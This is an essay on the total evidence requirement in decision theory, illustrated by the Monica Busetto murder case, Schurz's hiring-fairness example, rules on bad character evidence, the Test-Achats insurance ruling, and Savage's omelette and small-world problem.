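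Busetto's final sentence was 25 years. In the Ministero della Giustizia's *Interrogazione a risposta scritta n. 4-07992 dei deputati Dori e Zanella* (2026), the justice minister told two members of parliament that a Venice appeal court had imposed it on 17 October 2018. It became final on 8 January 2020, when the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, rejected Busetto's last appeal. LaPresse's *Condannata a 25 anni torna libera Monica Busetto* (2026) and other press reports also give 25 years. Taroni and colleagues report a life sentence, but the most recent judgment they cite is from April 2018, before the sentence changed.

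### Findings already in the file

Taroni and colleagues say that the court considered only the second laboratory's DNA result, although the file held at least three findings in Busetto's favour. A fingermark in the victim's blood on a wall of the flat matched neither Busetto nor the victim. Shoe marks at the scene matched none of Busetto's shoes. The first laboratory found none of the victim's blood on Busetto's slippers, carpets, cleaning rags and other belongings, although the killer must have had a lot of it on her. Taroni and colleagues quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who thought that cost should be the only reason for ruling evidence inadmissible, and in this case the laboratories had already done the work. Lindley's view conflicts with legal rules that exclude relevant evidence on purpose.

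The judges did discuss the first laboratory's failure to find DNA on the necklace, so the claim that they considered only one result is a little too strong. They attributed the failure to technique, since the first laboratory had swabbed the necklace, whereas the second had immersed it and so recovered material caught between the links. When the defence objected that three picograms was very little for a necklace the victim wore regularly, the appeal judges replied that whoever kept it after the murder had cleaned it. Either explanation could be true, but a court that explains away each awkward result separately does not consider how probable all the results together would be if the defendant were innocent.

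### What one fingermark does to the odds

The usual way to ask that question is with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares the probability of a finding on two hypotheses. It converts the odds before the finding into the odds after it:

odds of guilt after = odds of guilt before × P(finding | guilty) ÷ P(finding | innocent)

In one of Taroni and colleagues' examples, a court that has heard the DNA result gives Busetto a 0.9 probability of guilt, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose the probability that the fingermark would not match her is 0.1 if she is guilty and 0.9 if she is innocent. The mismatch is nine times as likely if she is innocent, so it divides the odds of guilt by nine, which leaves them at 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5.

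I. J. Good called the logarithm of this ratio the *weight of evidence*. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, as weights on a scale do. Unlike Keynes's weight, which only grows, Good's can favor either guilt or innocence. In natural logarithms, the mismatch has a weight of about 2.2 in favor of innocence, enough to cancel odds of 9 to 1 for guilt.

Evidence can also favour the false hypothesis. On these figures, one guilty defendant in ten would leave no matching mark, and its absence would be evidence of innocence with a weight of 2.2. But Good proved that the expected weight in favour of the true hypothesis is never negative. Here it is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76, whether Busetto is guilty or innocent.

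### Expected error

Taroni and colleagues also use *expected error*, a measure from Paul Horwich that, unlike Good's theorem, involves no choice between acts. Suppose a court gives guilt the probability p. If the defendant is guilty, the ideal probability would have been 1, so the court is off by 1 − p. If she is innocent, it would have been 0, and the court is off by p. Weighting each error by the probability that the court gives to that case,

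expected error = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is zero when the court is certain of guilt or innocence and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when it thinks the two are equally likely. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.18.

Now imagine that the court has yet to learn whether the fingermark matches. On the figures above there is a 0.18 probability that it won't (the same number as the expected error only because of the figures chosen). In that case the probability of guilt falls to 0.5 and the expected error becomes 0.5. Otherwise the mark matches, the probability of guilt rises to about 0.988, and the expected error is about 0.024. On average,

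0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.024 ≈ 0.11

so the court can expect the comparison to reduce its error from 0.18 to 0.11. This works for any figures. The average reduction is twice the variance of the court's updated probability, and a variance cannot be negative.

Taroni and colleagues' table repeats the calculation for starting probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These are some of the rows for 0.9:

| Probability of the finding if guilty | Probability of the finding if innocent | Odds of guilt after the finding | Expected error |
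|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.86 to 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.57 to 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.29 to 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 0.11 |

In the last two columns, the odds are those of a court that has seen the finding, while the expected error averages over both results the test might have given. Busetto's judges already had the result, so for them, taking the mismatch into account would have raised the expected error from 0.18 to 0.5.

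That is no reason to leave the fingermark out. Expected error is calculated from the judge's own probability, so a judge who is certain of guilt has an expected error of zero and may still be wrong. Expected error gives a reason to have the fingermark compared, but the reason to use a result that has already come in must be a different one. Brown's argument about plans provides that reason, because nobody deciding in advance how to treat the fingermark would plan to count a match against Busetto and ignore a mismatch.

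### Three findings together

Taroni and colleagues take the findings one at a time, but a court has to weigh them together. The following illustrative calculation assumes that each of the three findings is 3.5 times likelier if Busetto is innocent, which is one of the milder ratios in their table. It also assumes that the findings are independent given guilt and given innocence, so that once we know whether she is guilty, one finding tells us nothing about another.

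| | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| After the DNA match | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Adding the fingermark | 2.57 to 1 | 0.72 |
| Adding the shoe marks | 0.73 to 1 | 0.42 |
| Adding the clean household items | 0.21 to 1 | 0.17 |

None of the findings is decisive alone. Together they divide the odds by about 43.

Whether that should change the verdict depends on how bad a wrongful conviction is compared with a wrongful acquittal. Taroni and colleagues think no number can be put on a miscarriage of justice, but a rough one is enough here. If convicting one innocent person is as bad as acquitting ten guilty ones, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. A court that was 99% sure after the DNA match would be only 70% sure after the other three findings, and would have to acquit. It could still convict only if it had been more than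 about 99.8% sure after the DNA match.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. A killer who wore gloves would also be more likely to get rid of her shoes and wash thoroughly, so the absence of a fingermark, matching shoes and blood at home could all result from her caution. In the extreme case, where the three findings always occur together, they count as a single finding and the probability of guilt falls only to 0.72.

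Gloves wouldn't explain why somebody else's fingermark was on the wall in the victim's blood, but an accomplice would. Lazzarini's fourth interview gave the courts an account with two killers. If two women were in the flat, it isn't surprising that one left marks that don't match the other. The fingermark and the shoe marks are then weak evidence about Busetto, and with only the clean household items left to count, the answer is again about 0.72. But a court that relies on the fourth interview also has to account for the previous three, in which Lazzarini confirmed her original confession. Taroni and colleagues' calculations leave out her statements, which may well be more important than the shoe marks.

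All these probabilities were assigned without counting how often people who stab a neighbour get blood on their slippers or carpets. Taroni and colleagues accept this, and say that the relative sizes of the probabilities matter more than the exact values and that a court could use phrases such as "very unlikely" instead. This is reasonable for a single finding, where it is enough to see which side the finding favours. It helps less with several findings, because their combined strength depends on how strong each one is and how much they overlap, and words like "unlikely" don't specify either.

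### How much was the DNA match worth?

The starting probability of 0.9 depends on accepting the DNA match. Taroni, Bozza and Garbolino (2018) reviewed the laboratory documents in *Contaminazioni di un reperto con il DNA* and concluded that nobody could rule out contamination. The necklace had reached the second laboratory in the same parcel as twelve exhibits from the crime scene, though in a separate bag. One of those exhibits had a DNA concentration more than 10,000 times the necklace's. The laboratory's record of its working hours made no sense, since work that began at five in the afternoon stopped at one. The documents also didn't report how often the laboratory had contaminated samples.

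They reduce the value of the match to a ratio. The numerator is the probability that the necklace would carry this small amount of the victim's DNA if Busetto had torn it off her. The denominator is the probability that contamination would put the DNA there if the necklace was Busetto's own. They argue that because contamination can't be excluded, the ratio is 1 and the match is worthless.

This last step doesn't follow. The ratio is 1 only if contamination was as probable as a genuine transfer. If a genuine transfer had a probability of 0.5 and contamination 0.01, the match would still be 50 times as likely if Busetto had taken the necklace than if she hadn't. But a necklace that somebody wore regularly and lost in a violent struggle ought to carry more than three picograms of DNA. If the probability of finding so little was only 0.02, the ratio drops to 2, and the match is weak evidence.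 If the killer had cleaned the necklace, as the judges suggested, the ratio would rise again. The match may have been strong evidence or almost none, and without the laboratory's contamination record the courts had no good way to tell.

### The family photographs

In Italy, a person with a final conviction can ask a court to review it, but the requirements are strict. Busetto's lawyers based their first request partly on the discrepancies between the judgments against her and against Lazzarini. The Trento Court of Appeal rejected the request in March 2024. By then several geneticists had also questioned the DNA tests and the way the authorities had stored the necklace.

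The second request relied mainly on photographs that had not been in the file. Reporters from the television programme *Le Iene* found them in an album belonging to the victim's relatives. They date from the 1980s and show her wearing a necklace. Studio Cataldi's *Monica Busetto assolta dopo quasi 13 anni*, written by a lawyer who had taken up Busetto's case in parliament, gives the measurements. The prosecution had worked from a single photograph in which the victim's clothes hid part of her necklace, and had estimated its length at 58 centimetres, the same as the necklace from Busetto's flat. The album photographs show the whole necklace, and three forensic experts put its length at between 68 and 72 centimetres. This time the Venice prosecutor general's office also asked for a review.

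On 13 November 2026 the Trento court was due to hear witnesses but went straight to its verdict. It revoked the conviction, acquitted Busetto on the ground that she had not committed the crime, and ordered her release. She was 64 and had spent about twelve years in prison.

It is not clear what the court decided about the DNA. Sky TG24's *Condannata per omicidio e liberata dopo 13 anni, chi è Monica Busetto* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that the profile came from contamination. But it also quotes one of Monica Busetto's lawyers, Stefano Busetto, as saying that the court granted the review because of the photographs, which made it unnecessary to discuss how the authorities had handled the necklace. His account is probably more reliable because he was closer to the proceedings, but the court had not yet published its reasons when it freed her.

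The photographs bear on the DNA result because, if the necklace never belonged to the victim, her DNA must have reached it in some other way, and contamination becomes a much more likely explanation than it was in 2014. The photographs don't prove that the necklace wasn't hers, since she could have owned one necklace in the 1980s and worn another in 2012. The lawyer says that she was wearing the longer necklace until moments before she died, and the court's reasons may show what supports this.

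If the judges had used the whole file in 2014, they would have had strong grounds for doubt, but they would still have had the wrong figure of 58 centimetres. Correcting it took photographs that had existed for decades and that someone had to find by searching a family album. McLaughlin's advice to gather evidence as long as doing so is worthwhile would clearly have favoured that search, but only for someone who already suspected that the prosecution's measurement was wrong.

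## Hiring for a heavy job: leaving out evidence on purpose

Busetto's judges had no good reason to set the fingermark aside, but lawmakers sometimes forbid people to use evidence that everyone agrees is relevant. In a hiring case that Schurz discusses, a woodworking factory needs someone to run a wood chipper, which takes a lot of physical strength. Men are stronger than women on average, so an applicant's sex changes the probability that he or she will do the job well. The total evidence requirement therefore seems to require the factory to consider the applicant's sex, but anti-discrimination rules forbid it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, requires equality between women and men in employment.

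Schurz assumes the employer's statistics are accurate. If they merely reflected prejudice, there would be no conflict, because the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to use false beliefs.

### Testing for strength

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 60 of the men and 20 of the women are strong enough. Strong people succeed at the job with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.3, whatever their sex. If the factory knows only each applicant's sex,

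P(success | man) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

P(success | woman) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

so it will prefer any man to any woman. A strong woman, whose real chance of success is 0.9, loses even to the 40 men whose chance is 0.3.

Schurz's answer is that the factory should test the applicants' strength. More generally, employers should decide on the *directly relevant* properties, which are the most direct causes of job performance that they can find out about. Once the factory has an accurate test result,

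P(success | strong, woman) = P(success | strong, man) = 0.9

and the figure for applicants who aren't strong is 0.3 for both sexes. Strength *screens off* sex from success, which means that sex tells the factory nothing more once it knows how strong someone is. Sex is then irrelevant in Carnap's sense, so the factory can ignore it and still meet the total evidence requirement. It also hires better, since 90% of the people it picks will succeed instead of 66%.

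This works only if the factory measures all the important direct causes. If the job also takes patience, and applicants of one sex tend to be more patient, then sex will still predict success among equally strong people. An employer who isn't sure what matters can check its records for such differences, so more evidence can help show which properties are only indirectly relevant.

Schurz's model also rules out any direct influence of sex on performance. That is plausible for chipping wood but less so for work that depends on how other people react. His second example is a nursery school where young children, on average, accept female carers more readily. The school could observe how children respond to each applicant, and might then be able to leave sex out of the calculation. But if the children were wary of a man only because he was a man, choosing by their response would still count his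 sex against him.

### Sufficiency, independence and separation

Schurz turns his answer into a test of fairness. Let S be an applicant's score, here a pass or fail on the strength test. Let Q be how well the applicant would do the job and A the applicant's sex. A fair score, he proposes, must meet a criterion that researchers on fairness in machine learning call *sufficiency*:

P(Q | S, A) = P(Q | S)

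The condition is that men and women with the same score are equally likely to succeed. The strength test meets it because, for both men and women, the success rate is 0.9 among those who pass and 0.3 among those who fail.

*Independence* requires that men and women be equally likely to get each score:

P(S | A) = P(S)

The strength test violates this, because 60% of the men pass and only 20% of the women. To comply, the factory could pass 40 strong men and 40 women, of whom only 20 are strong enough. About 60 of these 80 people would succeed. If it passed the 80 strong people instead, 72 would succeed. A pass would also mean something different for each sex, since 90% of the men who passed would succeed but only 60% of the women.

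*Separation* looks at people who would do equally well and requires that their scores not depend on their sex:

P(S | Q, A) = P(S | Q)

The test also violates separation. Of the 66 men who would succeed, 54 are strong, so 82% pass. Of the 42 women who would succeed, only 18 are strong, so 43% pass. Most of the women who would do the job well fail the test. This is a real complaint against it, although the factory cannot yet tell these women from the others who fail. Schurz thinks separation suits a different question, in which Q is a property the applicant already has and S is a measurement of it that may be inaccurate. If Q is strength itself, an accurate test meets separation, because every strong applicant passes.

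Fairness requires more than sufficiency. A factory that gave every man a score of 0.66 and every woman a score of 0.42 would satisfy sufficiency, since everyone with the same score would be of the same sex. Schurz presents sufficiency only as a necessary condition, and he also requires, in his causal model, that sex not directly influence the score. This second condition rules out the factory's scoring rule, so preventing discrimination depends largely on it.

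### Preferring women on purpose

Supporters of affirmative action want employers to favour members of an underrepresented group even if they are less qualified on average. Schurz's example is a university that wants half its new professors of theoretical philosophy to be women, although women make up only about a quarter of the applicants. He takes no position on whether the university should want this, but he says such a policy doesn't conflict with the total evidence requirement, since the university has changed its utilities and Good's theorem holds for any utilities.

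The factory could do the same. Suppose it values a successful hire at 1 and adds 0.2 for hiring a woman. A strong woman is then worth 1.1, a strong man 0.9 and a woman who isn't strong 0.5, so the factory prefers them in that order. The probability of success is still 0.9 for strong candidates and 0.3 for the others. Sex now matters to the choice as a consideration, even though it is no longer evidence about performance.

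A ban on using applicants' sex as evidence can be described in a similar way. If judging applicants by their sex is bad in itself, then using that evidence isn't free in Good's sense. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain what makes such judgments bad or how bad they are.

### When the strength test is poor

The objection that Schurz finds hardest is that employers often cannot measure the directly relevant properties well. Suppose the test gives the right answer for 80% of applicants, both among the strong and among the rest. Then 56 men pass, of whom 48 are strong, and 32 women pass, of whom only 16 are strong. Their probabilities of success are

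P(success | pass, man) = (48 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.3) ÷ 56 ≈ 0.81

P(success | pass, woman) = (16 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.3) ÷ 32 = 0.60

The test treats both sexes identically, yet sex is relevant again, and the total evidence requirement requires the factory to prefer a man who passed to a woman who passed. Schurz accepts that this raises the average quality of the people hired but causes some unfairness, which he measures by counting pairs of applicants in which the employer prefers the less competent one.

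Schurz argues that an employer without good information usually makes things worse on both counts by choosing at random, as many people think it should. If the factory has no test and always prefers a man to a woman, it ranks 40 × 20 = 800 of the 10,000 man-woman pairs wrongly. If it tosses a coin for each pair, it ranks 2,800 wrongly, and the average probability of success falls from 0.66 to 0.54.

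The reply is correct on his measure, but that measure doesn't account for who suffers from the mistakes. When the factory always prefers men, strong women lose out in all 800 pairs. With the coin, strong women lose out in 400 pairs and strong men in 2,400. Someone who objects to discrimination because the same group always bears the errors could reasonably prefer the coin.

Schurz concludes that only more information about the directly relevant properties can remove the conflict. If the factory repeats the 80% test and the errors are independent, men who pass twice succeed with probability 0.88 and women with probability 0.78. After three passes, the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.86. Repeating the test is good advice when testing is cheap, but it doesn't help an employer who has to choose now.

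### A defendant's criminal record

Laws may exclude relevant evidence because it may mislead the people who use it, because using it may wrong the person they judge, or because the practice of using it may change how people behave. The main argument for keeping a defendant's past from a jury is that it misleads jurors.

Lindley, who thought only cost should keep evidence out of court, challenged this exclusion in 1985. Taroni and colleagues quote his complaint that English law did not let evidence of bad character raise the probability of guilt. But he allowed that "some material fact has been forgotten" in applying the theory to legal practice, and did not call the law wrong.

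Good's theorem assumes that people will update correctly. *A Practical Guide to Bad Character Evidence for Criminal Practitioners* (Rao, 2025) explains that Parliament regulates character evidence because people have often failed to control their prejudices. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds of guilt at 2 to 1, and a previous conviction is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty. The odds should rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86, which is below the threshold of 0.91 used for Busetto's case, so the jury should acquit. Jurors who treat the conviction as ten times as strong as it is will reach 60 to 1 and convict, while jurors who never hear of it will stay at 2 to 1 and acquit.

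Exclusion can also produce the wrong verdict. If the other evidence gives odds of 5 to 1, the conviction should raise them to 15 to 1, a probability of 0.94, and without it the jury will acquit someone it ought to convict. A total ban is therefore hard to defend, and England and Wales no longer have one. Official notes to the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* describe its approach as "inclusionary". Under section 101 of the Act, which was still in force in June 2026, a court may admit evidence of a defendant's bad character by any of seven routes. One is that the evidence is relevant to an important matter in dispute between the defendant and the prosecution. The defendant can ask the court to exclude evidence offered on that ground, and the court must do so if admitting it would make the trial too unfair. Lindley's description of English law is now out of date, and the law has moved some way towards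 his view.

It may move further. In Hansard's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Tenth sitting)* (2026), the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, explains a clause that would let courts treat a conviction for any type of domestic abuse, against any victim, as evidence of a tendency to commit other types. Another clause tightens the rules for evidence about complainants. Defence lawyers sometimes use a complainant's claim for compensation to suggest that they invented a sexual offence for money. Under the bill, the lawyers would need the judge's permission to do this, and the claim would need "substantial probative value" on a matter of substantial importance.

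Another remedy for misleading evidence is to tell jurors how to treat it. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Moves to Stop Rape Victims Being Judged* (2026), the government plans to amend the same bill so that judges must normally warn juries against myths about how victims of sexual offences behave. The bill had not become law when the report appeared on 3 December 2026.

### Accurate statistics that wrong people

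Better jurors would not remove the objection to hiring by sex, because the factory's figures are accurate and it uses them correctly. Sherrilyn Roush discusses a similar problem about whom to believe. Miranda Fricker's account of *testimonial injustice* concerns hearers who wrong a speaker by giving her too little credence. On her account, hearers should match their trust to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues that this norm is inadequate both morally and as a guide to belief.

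In *Epistemic Justice and the Principle of Total Evidence*, Roush argues that the accepted view cannot count the use of a true statistic as an injustice. On her account it can be one, because the wrong is judging a speaker by her identity instead of her reliability. She still holds that people must take all their evidence into account, and she rejects the popular view that a belief becomes unjustified because it is morally wrong. She argues that following the total evidence requirement encourages justice. The strength test suggests one way it could, since evidence about the individual can screen off group membership, making it irrelevant. But when such evidence is unavailable, group membership is not screened off, and Roush's moral objection to judging by identity still applies.

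The harder case arose in European insurance law. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same in new contracts, but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium made one for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged it, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exception was valid.

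Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, thought it was not. Women live longer on average and men cause more serious road accidents, but Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, objected to using sex as a "substitute criterion" for other features. Life expectancy also depends on work, diet, drugs and social conditions. Insurers find these harder to record and check than sex, but she thought this did not justify using sex instead. She compared the practice to using skin colour as a proxy for skin cancer risk when setting health premiums, which nobody would allow however good the statistics were.

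Kokott's argument goes beyond Schurz's. He would let an employer who cannot measure strength consider using applicants' sex instead, with some loss of fairness, whereas she would forbid an insurer to use sex even if nothing better were available. Excluding sex also makes some customers pay more. If the average man costs a car insurer €600 a year and the average woman €400, and equal numbers buy cover, a single premium has to be €500, which is €100 more than the average woman costs. Kokott accepted that some premiums would rise and others fall, and noted that nobody had claimed that equal premiums would seriously endanger insurers' finances.

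The court also struck down the exception, but on narrower grounds. According to the summary of the Court of Justice's *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the directive itself treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's aim. The exception has been invalid since 21 December 2012. The ruling therefore did not establish that using an accurate statistic about sex is always wrong.

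### Rules that change what people do

Routinely using evidence can also change the facts it is about. If factories hire by sex, training won't help a woman get hired even if she becomes strong enough for the job, so fewer women will train and the gap in strength will persist or grow. If factories use a strength test, training can help her get hired. A legislator setting a rule for all employers can't reasonably ignore this effect, though an employer filling one vacancy can.

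Sackman gave a reason of this kind for the bill's clause on earlier allegations. The clause would stop defence lawyers from suggesting, without a proper evidential basis, that a complainant had lied before. An earlier case that ended without a charge would not be enough by itself. She said this would help victims come forward. Good's theorem compares decisions in a trial already under way, but a rule of evidence also affects which cases come to trial, because people decide whether to report a crime partly by what they expect to face in court.

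Schurz (2024) makes a related point in *The Principle of Total Evidence* about instructions for building a bomb. Each person who receives the instructions will find them either useful or useless, so nobody is worse off for knowing them. Society may still do better to keep them secret, because the few who would use them can harm everyone else. Schurz concludes that the requirement still holds, because it concerns what serves each person's own aims, which may conflict with other people's. The same reply applies to the complainants, since a jury may judge its own case better with the extra evidence even if a rule that always admitted it would leave more crimes unreported.

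## Savage's omelette: choosing which states of the world to list

A formal procedure can also miss a consideration because nobody thought of it, or because including everything would take too long. The standard example comes from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage's table gives the outcome of each act in each state. The numbers are invented utilities.

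| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette: 6 | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed: 0 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 5.5 | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 4.5 |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed: 5 | Five-egg omelette: 5 |

If the egg is good with probability 0.95, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.7. Breaking it into the saucer has 0.95 × 5.5 + 0.05 × 4.5 = 5.45, and throwing it away has 5, so the cook should use the bowl.

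Now suppose guests are waiting for breakfast, so that a ruined omelette is worth −10. The expected value of using the bowl falls to 5.2, and the saucer, at 5.45, becomes the best choice. The guests' presence is not evidence about the egg, so 0.95 is still the right probability that it is good. A cook who forgot the guests would meet the total evidence requirement but still choose badly, because he would have put the wrong value for a ruined omelette in his table.

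One more fact can reverse the choice again. Savage considered a cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelette, and replied that such a cook should split the states, so that the table covers both conditions of the egg and both answers to the culinary question. Suppose that, if the egg is rotten, there is an even chance that the omelette survives and is worth 4. The bowl's expected utility is then

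0.95 × 6 + 0.025 × (−10) + 0.025 × 4 = 5.55

which beats the saucer. Savage dealt with later decisions in a similar way, by putting them into the acts. "Break into bowl" becomes several acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong, or doing the same and taking the family to a restaurant.

### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage defined a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. If a person took this literally, the table would have to cover everything he might ever care about, which Savage called the grand world. He would make only one decision in his life, choosing among complete plans for the rest of it. Savage found this idea useful for building the theory but "utterly ridiculous" as a procedure, because people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

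In practice, people use small worlds, such as the hospital's two-state table for Jones. A dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen can use a world with two states, each standing for 2,048 states of the larger world. Savage could not give criteria for choosing a small world. He thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience, but that people largely agree on it in practice.

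Nobody can simply list everything, because n yes-or-no considerations can produce 2ⁿ states, and the number of acts grows even faster. In Savage's framework, an act is any assignment of outcomes to states, so k outcomes give k^(2ⁿ) acts. The omelette table has six different outcomes, and with that number the totals are:

| Considerations | States | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,296 |
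| 5 | 32 | about 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 7 × 10⁷⁹⁶ |

The cook can perform only three of the 36 acts in the first row. One of the other 33 produces a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and destroys all the eggs if it is good. Savage needed such impossible acts because he derived a person's probabilities and utilities from that person's preferences among all the acts.

A cook who estimates the numbers directly can ignore the impossible acts. With ten considerations and three available acts, he still needs 1,023 probabilities (the last one follows from the rest) and 3,072 utilities. Assuming independence can sharply reduce the number of probabilities, but someone still has to think of the considerations.

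### When a small world gives the same answer

Savage also describes a man choosing between a sedan, a convertible and $1,000. The convertible will please him more if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money. An outcome in a small world is therefore really an uncertain prospect, and its utility is an average over details that the small world leaves out.

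Averaging can lead to mistakes. Suppose the man has a free ticket that wins him the convertible if next summer is dry, which he thinks has a probability of 0.5. The car would be worth 9 to him in a dry summer and 3 in a wet one, or 6 on average. With a small table that lists "convertible" as a single outcome, he would value the ticket at 0.5 × 6 = 3. But he wins the car only in a dry summer, so the ticket is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. If he could swap it for cash worth 4, he would take the cash if he used the small table and keep the ticket if he used a finer one.

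Savage found the condition that rules this out. For any two outcomes f and g in the small world, and any event B in it that has a positive probability,

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

The average difference in value between two outcomes must be the same whatever happens in the small world. The ticket doesn't meet this condition, since the convertible is worth 9 more than winning nothing if the summer is dry but only 6 more on average. An ordinary lottery meets it because the number on the winning ticket doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys a car.

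A small world can obey all of Savage's axioms and still fail this test. He called such a world a *pseudo-microcosm*. Its danger is that it yields probabilities that look perfectly respectable but are wrong. An observer who tried to work out the car buyer's beliefs from the tickets he preferred would conclude that he gives a dry summer a probability of

(0.5 × 9) ÷ (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.75

although his real probability is 0.5. Savage felt that the risk of being taken in was remote. But he admitted that he saw no way to verify the condition in general without taking the grand world "much too seriously". This is an awkward admission, because it means that checking whether the details matter requires some knowledge of the details.

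### Jeffrey's alternative

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a framework that is much less sensitive to how people divide up the states. In it, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and each proposition has both a probability and a utility. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S)

where the sum runs over the states S. The utilities belong to combinations of acts and states, so the car buyer's ticket causes no trouble. Holding it in a dry summer is worth 9 and in a wet one 0, which makes 4.5.

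The total is the same however finely a person divides the states, because the value of a coarse description has to be the average of the values of the finer ones. In the omelette example, breaking a rotten egg into the bowl leads to −10 or 4 with equal probability, so "bowl and rotten" has a value of −3. The two-state calculation then gives 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × (−3) = 5.55, as before.

Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, called the omelette the only example in Savage's book, but the book also includes the car buyer. The car buyer's difficulty is common, and it also arises in decisions about health insurance. *Decision Problems* points out that a table of incomes in good and poor health is not enough for Savage's theory. Savage requires the value of an outcome not to depend on the state, but money may be worth more to someone who is ill and has to pay for help. He also requires the states not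 to depend on the act, but people who have bought insurance may take less care of their health. To repair the table, the insurance buyer would have to list everything that links health to the value of money, such as help from friends and public services, and everything that links insurance to health. Savage's remaining requirement, that each state settle the outcome of each act, makes this harder because it is easiest to meet with vague outcomes, while outcomes need detail to have a fixed value.

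Jeffrey's framework drops these requirements. It also treats as acts only the propositions a person can make true at will, so nobody has to rank the miraculous omelettes. One drawback is that its probabilities are conditional on the act, which raises the question, disputed in Newcomb's problem, of whether an act should count as evidence.

Jeffrey lets people leave the states coarse as long as their utilities are the right averages, but the cook still has to consider the consequences of ruining the omelette this morning to get those averages right. The framework does not help him if he has forgotten his guests. He will assign 0 to "bowl and rotten", and every finer table he builds from the same beliefs will give the same average.

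### Deciding what to add

Some economists conclude that Bayesian decision theory applies only in small worlds. They reason that Savage expected people to test their beliefs by asking what they would think after every possible course of events, and to adjust their answers until they were consistent. This requires listing those events in advance. In a larger world, a surprise may be a good reason to think again from the beginning instead of conditionalizing on it.

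Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, take the related view that the axioms are more compelling when the states are naturally given than when an analyst has constructed them. They also think that people with too little information to form a probability should admit it. The two conditions of an egg are a clear example of naturally given states, whereas an analyst would have to construct a list of every way a car might disappoint its owner. The restriction to small worlds is a sensible warning, but Savage had no rule for telling which worlds are small enough, and most people who want help with a hard decision are not in a small world.

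Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which a limited table is good enough. Let r be the utility from the matters a person has considered and s the utility from everything else. Their condition on utilities is that the total has the form

u = r + s + k × r × s

where k is a constant and both 1 + kr and 1 + ks are always positive. Rearranging gives u = s + (1 + ks) × r. The neglected matters can therefore add to the total or magnify all the differences in r by the same factor, but they can't change the relative sizes of those differences. Their other condition is that the uncertain events the person has considered are independent of those she hasn't. Then, for any choice about the neglected matters,

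E(u) = E(s) + E(1 + ks) × E(r)

so the act with the highest expected r also has the highest expected u. If k is zero, the utilities simply add up and independence isn't needed.

Grant and Quiggin show that these conditions hold for people who care only about the total money they end up with and whose caution about a gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are, provided that the risks are independent. Such a person can decide about one gamble without thinking about the others. For a similar reason, the cook can probably ignore whether to insure his house against floods. But he can't ignore his guests, because they increase the difference between a six-egg omelette and a ruined one from 6 to 16, while the loss from washing a saucer stays at 0.5.

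Grant and Quiggin's result has the same weakness as Savage's condition, since only someone who knows what the person has overlooked can check it. They also remark that assigning probabilities to every state and planning for every contingency is so demanding that formal analyses include a number of propositions that is "commonly quite small". An informal rule may loosely cover a much broader range of considerations. For example, a cook who thinks only "people are coming, so better be careful" will break the egg into the saucer first.

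*Decision Problems* more practically recommends weighing the quality of the decision against the effort of reaching it. A feature is more relevant the more the expected utilities vary across its plausible values. The person must also be able to judge it, since there is no point in listing the weather if one has no idea whether it will rain. In the first omelette table, the bowl stays best as long as the egg is good with a probability above 0.9, so the cook needn't worry whether the probability is 0.94 or 0.96. With the probability at 0.95, the bowl stays best as long as a ruined omelette is worth more than −5. A cook who works this out can ask whether anything would make a ruined omelette that bad, and he has a fair chance of remembering the guests.

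*A theory of requisite decision models* turns this kind of check into a stopping rule. Decision analysts build a rough model with the people who have to decide, show them the results and use any unease to improve it. If the model recommends breaking the egg into the bowl and someone feels uneasy, the analysts ask why. The analysts also vary the numbers to see whether new intuitions arise. When none do, the model is *requisite*, meaning that its form and content are sufficient to solve the problem.

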